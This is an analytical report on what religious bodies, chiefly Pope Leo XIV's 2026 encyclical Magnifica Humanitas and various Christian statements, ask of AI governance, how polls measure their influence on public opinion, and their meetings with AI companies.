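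To show that a particular company used the Call for ethics-washing, a critic would need evidence that it signed for the sake of its reputation and broke the principles anyway. Without audits, this is difficult to prove, and a company that takes the principles seriously has no independent way to show that it does.

The Rome Call explicitly asks for new regulation, so the common criticism that companies use voluntary ethics codes to keep regulation away fits it poorly. A company that signed the Call and then lobbied against all AI laws would contradict the text, and journalists could point that out.

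The Call's defenders reply that voluntary principles give people a shared vocabulary that legislators can use later, and the RenAIssance Foundation argues that the Call contributes to "a common language". There is some evidence that its language has spread. The foundation reported that Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, called for the practical application of "algorethics" in a speech at the UN in September 2023. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General appointed Benanti to a 38-member advisory body on AI. The foundation's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying in Hiroshima that the Call "embodies the spirit needed for global AI governance".

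These are signs of attention and access. Meloni's speech is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Italian government helped to write the Call. If a more neutral government used the word, that would suggest it had spread further.

Most of the Call's other vocabulary was already in use. OECD governments had adopted principles on transparency, security and accountability in May 2019, nine months before the Call, though the foundation describes the Call as "the first attempt" to set out ethical criteria for AI with common values. The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in April 2019, and the word "algorethics" does not appear in the Act.

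## What do religious bodies ask for on AI, and where do they disagree?

Most religious bodies that have taken a position on AI agree that people must stay in control of it and answer for what it does. They disagree about whether armies may use it to help choose targets and whether their own country should race to build it. Some also want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their most comprehensive text is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical that Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026 and published ten days later.

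### What does the encyclical ask for?

Leo signed the encyclical exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII took up the cause of industrial workers. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education had already published a note on human and artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*, in 2025. According to a commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the note discussed schools, health care, work and war, and warned against lethal autonomous weapons. Leo covers many of the same topics, but an encyclical carries more weight with Catholics than a departmental note.

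Catholic teaching accepts private property but holds that God gave the earth's goods to everyone, so owners must use them in ways that benefit others. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) extends this to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data (paragraph 67). He argues that if a few companies hold these without adequate ways of sharing them, people who are already excluded fall further behind. He adds that many people contribute to data, so its ownership cannot be left solely in private hands (paragraph 108). He doesn't propose an alternative owner, and asks only for creative thinking about how to manage data as a shared good. A government could respond with a public data trust, a duty to license data to rivals or a tax, and these would have very different effects.

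Paragraphs 71 and 72 concern subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should not take over what families, local communities and associations can do for themselves. Catholics have often used it to argue against an overbearing state. Leo applies it to technology companies, because they now decide who gets services and economic opportunities and what people see online. He asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and a way for people to appeal. He also wants governments and international institutions to make sure schools, local communities and religious bodies have a say.

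In paragraph 104 he rejects the idea that AI is a neutral tool which people can use well or badly, because every system reflects choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. If a bank's software treats some applicants as less worthy and gives them no appeal, the design is unjust even if the bank uses it exactly as the developer intended. In paragraph 105 he therefore calls for clear responsibility at every stage, so that someone has to justify each decision, monitor it and put right any harm.

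Leo accepts that society should sometimes adopt AI more slowly, because laws and institutions take longer to develop than the technology does. He thinks appeals to ethics are not enough without strong laws, independent oversight and informed users. He does not say how to decide when to slow down or by how much.

Leo's doubts about alignment are mostly about who chooses the values. A company could align a model perfectly with its own moral outlook, which would then influence millions of people who had never debated it. In paragraph 107, Leo asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks that developers use, and for "shared standards of social justice". He does consider it important to give AI good values, as he says in paragraph 198.

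Countries disagree about social justice, and Leo does not explain whose standards should prevail in a model used worldwide. Public agreement about values would also be of little use if developers could not make a system follow them reliably. Leo recognises part of this technical problem in paragraph 98, where he writes that even AI's designers have a limited understanding of how it works, and calls for more research.

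### What does "disarming" AI mean?

In paragraph 110, Leo uses "disarm" for more than weapons. He wants to free AI from a competitive mentality in which companies and governments pursue ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets to dominate. For him, disarming AI also means denying that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and breaking monopolies so that different cultures can shape the technology. He thinks regulation alone is not enough.

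The encyclical inspired "The Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace", which a conference of Nobel laureates, former heads of state, scientists and religious leaders adopted in July 2026, according to Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026). But disarming AI would be harder to check than ordinary disarmament, because Leo sets no limit on computing power or model size that would show whether it had been done. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty could count the mines they destroyed.

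He is more exact about actual weapons. Paragraph 198 forbids people to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, and paragraph 199 sets out three criteria for judging military AI:

- **Responsibility:** it must be possible to identify the people who designed, trained, authorised and used a system, and to hold them to account.
- **Time:** speed and efficiency must not be the main motive for irreversible decisions.
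- **Civilians:** target selection must not confuse civilians with combatants, and technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face makes killing easier to accept.

Leo derives three requirements from these criteria. Military systems must let investigators reconstruct how a decision came about, lethal force must stay under effective human control, and governments need a shared framework to slow the arms race. The first is the easiest to test, because an inspector could ask for the records. "Effective" control is harder to define. An officer with twenty seconds to approve each target has formal control, but Leo's criterion about time suggests he would not consider it effective.

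### Who else has taken a position?

Other Christians welcomed the encyclical, including Bishop Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, who chairs the central committee of the World Council of Churches (WCC) and expressed gratitude for it (WCC, *What kind of world are we hoping to build?*, 2026). In June 2023, before Leo became pope, the committee had asked member churches to press their governments for swift regulation of AI (WCC, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*, 2023).

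American evangelicals started earlier still, in April 2019, when the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, launched a set of principles. Christianity Today (2019) reported that about 65 evangelical leaders had endorsed them. Four years later the Convention passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which the ERLC describes as the first statement on AI by any denomination. It calls on leaders to develop and regulate AI "with the utmost care and discernment". It names no law, product or deadline, so a company or government could endorse all of it without changing what it does.

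American religious leaders became more openly political in 2025:

- In May, evangelical and other Christian leaders wrote to President Trump about the AI race.
- In October, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement on AI ethics in Rome, and some of them also signed a secular call to prohibit superintelligence.
- In November, a broader group urged Congress not to override state AI laws.

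Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs have also signed joint texts, notably an appeal on AI and war from a 2024 meeting in Hiroshima. They were less involved in the American texts. The November letter's signers include 19 rabbis and one person from the Buddhism & AI Initiative, but it lists no Muslim, Hindu or Sikh organisation. The October statement came only from Christians and Jews. The most detailed demands therefore reflect mainly Christian, and often American, concerns.

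Nearly all these texts appeal to human dignity, and many base it on the belief that God made people in his own image. But the signers draw different conclusions from it. Southern Baptists use it to argue that human worth does not depend on ability. In August 2025, a consultation in South Korea organised by the WCC with several Protestant world bodies used it to condemn an economy that treats people as consumers, gig workers or raw data. The table separates the shared values from the most specific demands.

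| Issue | Shared value | Most specific demand | Main disagreement or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People remain responsible for what AI does | Records that let investigators reconstruct military decisions (Leo XIV) | What counts as control |
| Weapons | A machine should not decide to kill | An end to AI in every step of military targeting (WCC and others) | Whether AI may advise on targets |
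| Work | Work is part of human dignity | Verifiable protection for workers whenever AI is introduced (Leo XIV) | Who should pay for it |
| Children | Children need special protection | Legal age limits and accountable online services (Leo XIV) | How strict the limits should be |
| Concentration of power | AI should benefit everyone | Cheaper technology for poorer countries (2025 consultation in South Korea) | Whether private control is itself a problem |
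| Superintelligence | People should not build AI they cannot control | A prohibition until two conditions are met (October 2025 statement) | Whether to prohibit it or only urge caution |
| AI consciousness | AI cannot bear moral responsibility | None | What would follow if an AI could suffer |
| Regulation and competition | Governments should set some rules | No federal override of state AI laws (November 2025 letter) | Whether to win the AI race or end it |

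### Do they agree about weapons?

Religious leaders widely oppose autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision. In April 2026, twenty of them wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress that a machine must never decide to take a life, Axios (2026) reported. They thought the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" was ill-defined, and pointed out that the defence secretary could change the policy without asking Congress.

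The WCC goes further. It has called for a pre-emptive ban on "killer robots", and in June 2026 it joined a civil society statement that also addresses systems that only advise soldiers. The statement asks companies and governments to halt the use of AI throughout the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to the World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026), this covers decision support, target generation and large language models. The WCC was one of 226 signatories, according to Palombaro's *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare* (2026), so the text may not express what churches would have written by themselves.

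The Southern Baptist principles of 2019 are much more accepting of military AI. They say that it could reduce loss of life if armies follow the traditional rules of just war and humans oversee lethal action. Leo calls just war theory "outdated" in paragraph 192, though he still allows self-defence in the strictest sense.

Suppose an army's software lists a hundred suspected enemy positions, and an officer reviews each one before ordering a strike. The 2019 principles and the April letter would probably both permit this, because a human decides. Leo would want to know how long the officer had, what records the software kept and how well it protected civilians. The statement that the WCC signed would rule it out. These religious leaders could all say they support human control, but they would give a government different advice about a system that armies might buy.

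### Should countries race to build advanced AI?

The sharpest conflict is between Leo and the American Christians who wrote to Trump in May 2025. In their letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they told the president that the United States has no alternative to winning the AI race and asked for AI development to accelerate "responsibly". Leo wants to end the race. PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* described his position on weapons as another likely source of conflict with the Trump administration, which had worked to deregulate AI.

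The letter's tone suited Trump. Its lead signers were Johnnie Moore, who served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at his 2017 inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. They credited "Divine Providence" with making Trump the world's leader on AI. Campaigners for debt relief had approached Jesse Helms in much the same way. But the letter's main request was small, and Trump could have granted it without restricting any company. It asked for an advisory council, or an existing agency with the same job, that would include religious people and ethicists.

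Participants in the 2025 consultation in South Korea objected to the AI race because of its effects on poorer countries. According to the World Council of Churches' *Faith communities issue urgent call to transform AI from profit to life*, they accused industrialised nations and multinational companies of building a "digital empire" that repeats colonial exploitation. They asked governments to secure data sovereignty, which generally means a country's control over data about its own people, and asked companies to sell technology to the Global South at lower prices. They also complained about mines that employ children and data centres that use scarce water.

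Their criticism of concentrated power overlaps with Leo's, but they blame global capitalism more directly. Leo accepts that running a business can be a true vocation if it creates dignified work (paragraph 157). The letter to Trump describes its writers as "pro-economic prosperity" and doesn't object to large technology companies as such.

The November 2025 letter to Congress, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), showed more agreement. Its signers opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The signers supported a strong federal framework as long as it did not replace state laws, and argued that people close to a community often understand its needs best. Leo makes a similar argument about subsidiarity, though he applies it mainly to companies.

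Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed that letter, as did the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group, and the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. The coalition could be broad because its main demand was a vote against one measure. Signers who would disagree about what a state AI law should contain could still agree that states should be free to pass one.

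### Should anyone build superintelligence?

The letter to Trump opposes only "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", so it would allow superintelligence if developers learned to control it.

The Rome statement of October 2025 adds public consent as a condition for building superintelligence. Its signers held that nobody should build it before people agree that it is safe, that humans can control it and that the public wants it, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) reported that the American Security Foundation sponsored the summit where they signed.

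The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched a statement calling for a prohibition. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists among them Moore, Kim and Paolo Benanti, the priest who helps lead the foundation behind the Rome Call.

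Moore signed the letter to Trump, the Rome statement and the call for a prohibition. The three positions are compatible if the United States races to build useful tools and nobody builds superintelligence. But the letter does not explain what the country should do if a rival builds superintelligence anyway.

The conditions for lifting a prohibition are also vague. Neither October text specifies how many scientists make up a consensus or how governments should measure public support. A strict reader could treat the conditions as requiring a near-permanent ban, while a developer might argue that a favourable poll and a conference declaration had met them. A law would also need a way to tell in advance whether a planned system would be superintelligent.

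The similarity between these texts is weaker evidence of religious agreement than it seems, because religious leaders did not all arrive at the wording independently. The Future of Life Institute hosts the letter to Trump and organised the call for a prohibition, and the Rome statement from the same month sets almost the same conditions. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also spoke on a WCC panel about artificial general intelligence in February 2026. Religious leaders may still sincerely share his concerns.

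Speakers at a World Council of Churches panel attended by more than 200 people discussed competition between the United States and China, but *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026) reported no agreed position on superintelligence. In his section on governing AI, Leo asks for caution and sometimes a slower pace, but does not propose a prohibition. In their resolution, Southern Baptists expect AI to surpass humans in particular ways. They also affirm that no technology can take over God's power, which may reassure believers but is not a policy for preventing accidents.

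### What do they want for workers and children?

One of Leo's most practical requests is that verifiable measures protect workers' jobs, retraining and participation whenever an employer introduces automation or AI (paragraph 156). He also wants companies to count the quality of work among their measures of success. A union could check whether an employer had retrained its staff, but Leo doesn't say how much protection is enough or whether the employer or the state should pay for it.

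Leo does not think that replacing lost wages would solve the problem. Financial help may be necessary in an emergency, but he argues in paragraphs 149 and 154 that people also need work to develop and to take part in the community. The evangelicals who wrote to Trump had a similar worry, and claimed that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where nobody needs to work. Leo would go further than they did in limiting business decisions, since in paragraph 152 he rejects pursuing profit through choices that systematically sacrifice jobs.

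Participants in the South Korean consultation asked governments to safeguard workers displaced by automation. The letter to Congress focused on people who still have jobs and called for protecting them from opaque and exploitative decisions by algorithms. These demands are compatible but would lead to different laws, one on redundancy and retraining and the other on how employers use software to manage staff.

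Religious bodies agree most easily on protecting children. In paragraph 142, Leo supports legal age limits and wants online services to bear responsibility instead of leaving parents to cope alone. The letter to Congress asks for protection from "predatory digital environments" and for action against AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed a declaration on children's dignity at the Vatican in November 2025, alongside a pontifical committee, according to Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance's *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agreement would probably be harder to reach on a specific minimum age, or on who pays when a chatbot harms a child.

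### Could an AI be conscious?

Leo writes with certainty in paragraph 99 that current AI systems have no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain and do not understand what they produce. But in paragraph 98 he accepts that their internal processes remain largely unknown, so his certainty must come from a view of what experience requires, such as a body and relationships, rather than from examining the systems. A philosopher who thinks consciousness depends on how a system processes information need not share that certainty.

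Southern Baptists reach a similar position for different reasons. The 2019 principles deny that technology can have moral agency or responsibility, as Religion News Service's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported. The 2023 resolution bases human worth on a status that God gives, not on ability, so a machine could match every human ability without acquiring that status. Lacking that status would not settle whether the machine could suffer, since most Christians believe that animals can suffer but not that God made animals in his image.

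For now, the main practical use of these claims is to assign blame. If an AI cannot be responsible for anything, a general cannot blame the software for a strike on a school, and a bank cannot blame it for unfairly turning down a customer.

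## Have religious statements changed public attitudes to AI?

There is no good evidence yet that religious statements have changed what the public thinks about AI. After Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, a poll found that most Americans agreed with two of its ideas, but many probably already held similar views. The best before-and-after survey found little change in general attitudes to AI that summer, though it could easily have missed a small effect among Catholics.

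### What did Americans agree with?

The most relevant poll, Economist/YouGov (2026), began four days after the encyclical came out and questioned 1,604 adult citizens between 29 May and 1 June. It found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 22% thought the pace was about right and 1% thought it was too slow. It also asked whether people agreed with five statements, which YouGov had adapted from remarks by Leo and prominent figures in AI.

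| Statement, in summary | Adapted from | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feels no joy or pain and has no inner knowledge of love or work | Pope Leo XIV | 83% | 7% |
| AI will make unimaginable new things possible | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% | 21% |
| AI is welcome if people keep their capacity for relationship and love | Pope Leo XIV | 61% | 22% |
| AI will change jobs as earlier tools did | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% | 30% |
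| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | 22% | 50% |

Scanlon wrote in *Poll*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, that these Americans "agreed with Pope Leo". The survey did not tell them who had made any of the statements. Scanlon also wrote that the 61% agreed AI can do good as long as human dignity is protected, but the statement they read was about relationships and love and did not mention dignity.

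YouGov (2026) found that people who liked Leo and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates, and concluded that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a broad coalition around those ideas. But it does not show that he changed anyone's mind, because a person who agreed in June might also have agreed in April. Naming him in the survey would not have solved this problem, because some people would still have agreed because they already held the view, and others because they like the Pope.

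The statement about relationships and love was also easy to accept, because AI enthusiasts could agree with its positive view of the technology and sceptics could agree with its condition. Slightly more people agreed with Google's chief executive than with this statement.

There is some direct evidence that Americans held similar views before the encyclical. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey in which 825 American adults estimated how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience, defined to include feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median answer was 5%. The question differs too much from YouGov's for a direct comparison, but the answers suggest that few people believed AI could feel anything two years before Leo denied it. The same respondents gave a median chance of 60% that such a system would exist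 by 2100, so people can agree with Leo about today's AI without ruling out a conscious AI later.

Researchers at Elon University had also found that Americans shared several of the encyclical's concerns, including the effect of AI on meaning and purpose in life, according to the Weirton Daily Times (2026). Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reported that many Catholics surveyed in March 2026 already thought AI should serve people rather than replace them. That survey came from a company that sells software to churches, so it deserves less weight than the others.

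### Did opinion change after the encyclical?

YouGov's polls recorded less concern about the pace of AI after the encyclical, but a change in the answer options can explain the drop. On 9–11 May, two weeks before its release, 71% of Americans told The Economist/YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast, compared with 65% afterwards. The May poll did not offer "don't know" as an answer, and 12% of people chose it in the later one. Without them, the later figure would be about 74%.

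Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result for February, when 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure. That 63% is equivalent to 75% of those with an opinion. The three adjusted figures, 75%, 71% and 74%, show no sign of a jump in late May. However, they come from differently worded questions, and people who are unsure might not divide in the same way as everyone else if they had to choose.

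Every year since 2021, Pew has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in late June 2026. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the 2025 survey had a similar margin, the two-point rise could easily be chance.

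The only large change in the series came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a much more likely cause than anything a church did. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, through the Hiroshima meeting of 2024 and the American religious leaders' statements of 2025. The polls provide no evidence that concern would have fallen without those statements, though it might have.

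The strongest evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the centre asked the same people the same questions before and after the encyclical. It surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover everyone in each survey, and the last covers only those who took part in both. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval. If it includes zero, the change could be due to chance.

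| View | February–March | June–July | Change among the same people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

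The survey recorded a large rise in opposition to data centres within four months, so it could detect a shift of that size. The encyclical is unlikely to have caused this rise, since people's general view of AI barely moved and opposition rose at least as much among Republicans (from 39% to 54%) as among Democrats (from 57% to 69%). People were more likely reacting to plans for construction near their homes.

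The result on regulation is the most interesting for Leo's supporters, because he asked for strong laws and the change fell just short of statistical significance. But the Annenberg survey cannot show whether the encyclical caused the change, because it did not report answers by religion and four months of other news could have had the same effect.

The encyclical also did not make AI a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. More than a quarter thought that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Politicians have little reason to fear voters over an issue that so few consider a priority, whatever voters believe about its dangers.

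### Could the polls have missed a small change?

Ordinary polls are poor at detecting small changes, especially within one religion. Pew's survey of 26 May to 1 June 2026 included 1,848 Catholics, an unusually large number, but its margin of error for them was still 3.2 points. If 50% of them gave a particular answer, the true figure for all American Catholics would probably lie between 46.8% and 53.2%.

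Comparing two surveys adds uncertainty, because either could be off. Suppose Pew asked two separate samples of this size about AI, one before the encyclical and one after. The margin for the difference between them would be:

√(3.2² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.5 points

The margin of error for the change between the two surveys is smaller than 6.4 points, the sum of their margins, because the surveys are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. Even so, a rise in concern from 50% to 54% could be real but too small to distinguish from chance.

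Pope Leo's encyclical could make many American Catholics more concerned about AI without the Annenberg survey or Pew's yearly question reliably detecting the change. In July 2015, 40% of American Catholics knew about Pope Francis's climate encyclical. If the same share heard about Leo's, and one in ten of them became concerned as a result, concern among Catholics would rise by four points. Catholics made up about 19% of the people in Pew's survey, so concern among all Americans would rise by less than one point. To measure the change among Catholics to within two points, Pew would need about 9,500 Catholics in each survey, nearly as many people as its entire sample of 9,750.

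Interviewing the same people twice measures a change in opinion more precisely than interviewing a new sample of the same size. In the Annenberg survey, it reduced the margin of error for the change in views of AI's impact from 4.8 points to 3.7. A survey that re-interviewed a few thousand Catholics and asked whether they had heard of the encyclical would test its effect much better than any poll so far.

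These surveys make a large national effect unlikely. The Annenberg interval is consistent with a rise of about two points in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm the country, but not with a rise of ten. Religious statements could have had an effect that large only if something else had made people more optimistic at the same time.

### Has anyone tested a religious message about AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a religious leader's message changes people's views on AI. Researchers could easily run one by adapting Ladini and Faggiana's Italian experiment on basic income. They could use YouGov's statements about AI and tell a random half of respondents that the statements came from Pope Leo.

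The closest existing work is about the effect of thinking about God, rather than hearing from clergy. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that Karatas and Cutright (2023) found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems. So a religious setting might make people more comfortable with AI even when the preacher warns about it. That is only a guess, because a reminder of God is very different from a pope's argument.

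An experiment could show whether Leo's name makes a statement more persuasive to people who read it, but not how many people come across the statement in ordinary life.

### Has the dispute with Trump made Leo less persuasive?

Leo has become less popular with Catholic Republicans, which could weaken his influence on AI. Among Catholics who support or lean towards the Republican Party, Pew found that unfavourable views of him rose from 6% in summer 2025 to 22% in its survey of 26 May to 1 June 2026, while favourable views fell from 84% to 72% (Smith, 2026, *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*). Among their Democratic counterparts, unfavourable views rose only from 2% to 5%.

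The decline followed a public dispute between Leo and President Trump over the war in Iran. In April, Leo spoke out against war and blamed it on unnamed leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence". Trump called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy" on social media. Among Catholic Republicans, 39% thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, and 32% thought Trump had been too critical of Leo.

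Pew started interviewing the day after the encyclical came out, so its survey alone cannot rule out that AI contributed to the decline. YouGov's polls make a link unlikely. In mid-April, Republicans of all religions already viewed Leo more negatively than positively, by 13 points, while Democrats viewed him more positively than negatively, by 76 points (YouGov, 2026). The share of all Americans with a favourable opinion of him was 55% both in April and after the encyclical.

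Leo also became better known. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of American adults who had never heard of him fell from 27% to 19% between its two surveys. The share who liked him hardly changed, but the share who disliked him rose from 8% to 18%. Many of the people who recently learned who he is may know him for his quarrel with Trump.

Buckley found that Francis's influence on environmental questions depended mostly on whether people already approved of him. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* puts Leo's favourable rating among Catholic Republicans at 67%, compared with 90% for Francis at a similar point, in 2015. Even with that advantage, Francis did little to change conservatives' views on climate change.

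Leo has one advantage over Francis because Americans are less divided about AI than they were about climate change. In YouGov's poll after the encyclical, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The parties are further apart on regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Some Republicans who want more regulation might support it less if they associated it with Leo, so campaigners may sometimes do better to use his arguments without naming him.

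Among Catholics who go to Mass at least once a week, 85% view the Pope favourably, and they are the people most likely to hear a priest discuss the encyclical. But people who like him don't necessarily follow him. *Magnifica Humanitas is not so bad for digital minds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Catholics "hardly agree with the Pope when they vote", and predicts that his denial of AI consciousness will have almost no effect on American policy about it.

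### Are religious people more wary of AI?

Religious people do not seem to be uniformly hostile to AI, and some use it for purposes that worry their leaders. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, describes two studies run in March and September 2025 with a total of 695 Americans. As the researchers expected, people who reported praying and attending services more often also reported seeking moral advice from AI chatbots more often.

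The link was moderate, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Religious practice therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. Much of the link seemed to come from a general habit of seeking moral advice, since religious people also consulted friends, family and other non-religious sources more often. To a lesser extent, they were more likely to see chatbots as an authority on moral questions.

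The studies cannot show that religion causes people to consult chatbots. The participants came from an online panel, more than half were Christian, and each study included only four Muslims and four Jews. Some people may also tend to report doing everything often, which would exaggerate the correlation. But the finding suggests that hearing religious teaching regularly does not by itself keep people from asking a chatbot for moral guidance. Zheng and colleagues contrast this finding with the Vatican's warnings, including Leo's against treating AI as an oracle. They collected their data before the encyclical, so participants could not have been disregarding it.

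There is less research from other countries. Palm and colleagues describe a study of Polish university students by Kozak and Fel (2024), in which strongly religious students seemed more prone to fear AI than others. They also cite Jackson and colleagues (2023), who used data from 68 countries and found that exposure to robots and AI may contribute to a decline in religion. If that is right, the spread of AI could shrink the audience for religious leaders' statements about it.

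A message about AI from Pope Leo might be more persuasive outside the United States, where fewer people would interpret it in light of his quarrel with Trump. Pew found that Catholics in Latin America generally have positive views of him, so the region would be a good place to test this.

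## Have religious leaders changed what AI companies do?

Religious leaders have gained access to several AI companies since late 2025, but no company appears to have publicly credited them with a change to a product, a policy or a release. Anthropic, which develops Claude, comes closest. It thanked a bishop and a priest for comments on the document that sets out Claude's values, and one of its discussions with scholars led to an experiment that made Claude behave better in tests.

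### Who has met whom?

| Date | Meeting | Organiser | AI companies present | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Conference on children and AI at the Vatican | Child-protection groups | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Declaration on children's dignity |
| March 2026 | Two-day summit with Christian leaders | Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced |
| April 2026 | First "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, in New York | Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | None announced |
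| May 2026 | Presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican | Holy See | Anthropic | None announced |

According to Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*, the Vatican conference brought executives together with politicians, religious leaders and campaigners, including Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after using an AI chatbot. Landmine campaigners had similarly brought survivors to meet diplomats. Pope Leo asked for updated data protection laws and ethical standards for AI, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration. But bereaved families have also sued OpenAI and Google, so the lawsuits would be a more obvious explanation if either company improved its protection of children.

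Anthropic held its summit at its headquarters in late March. About 15 Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business attended, according to Business Report's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post article. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm, what attitude it should take to being shut down, and whether it could be called a "child of God". One participant said they spent most of the time with researchers who study how Claude works internally.

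By May, Anthropic had broadened its discussions to include people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). It later consulted a Hindu monk (Ramesh, *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*, 2026). *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, describes months of meetings with dozens of scholars, including an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Anthropic gave participants nondisclosure agreements and insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential.

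Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its research into how Claude works, attended the presentation of Leo's encyclical on 25 May, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. His attendance shows that the company had access to the Vatican. Leo had signed the text ten days earlier, so Olah's attendance could not have affected it, though previous contacts might have.

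### What became of the Faith-AI Covenant?

The Faith-AI Covenant is an attempt to write principles that religious leaders and AI companies can share. It is organised by the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities in Geneva. The alliance began in 2018 by working with religious leaders on extremism, human trafficking and child protection, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. The alliance's partner is Precognition, a London technology firm run by Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics.

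Shields said the goal was an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies would abide by, according to *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report on the New York meeting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The religious participants included Hindus, Sikhs, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, warned that religious communities "see priorities differently".

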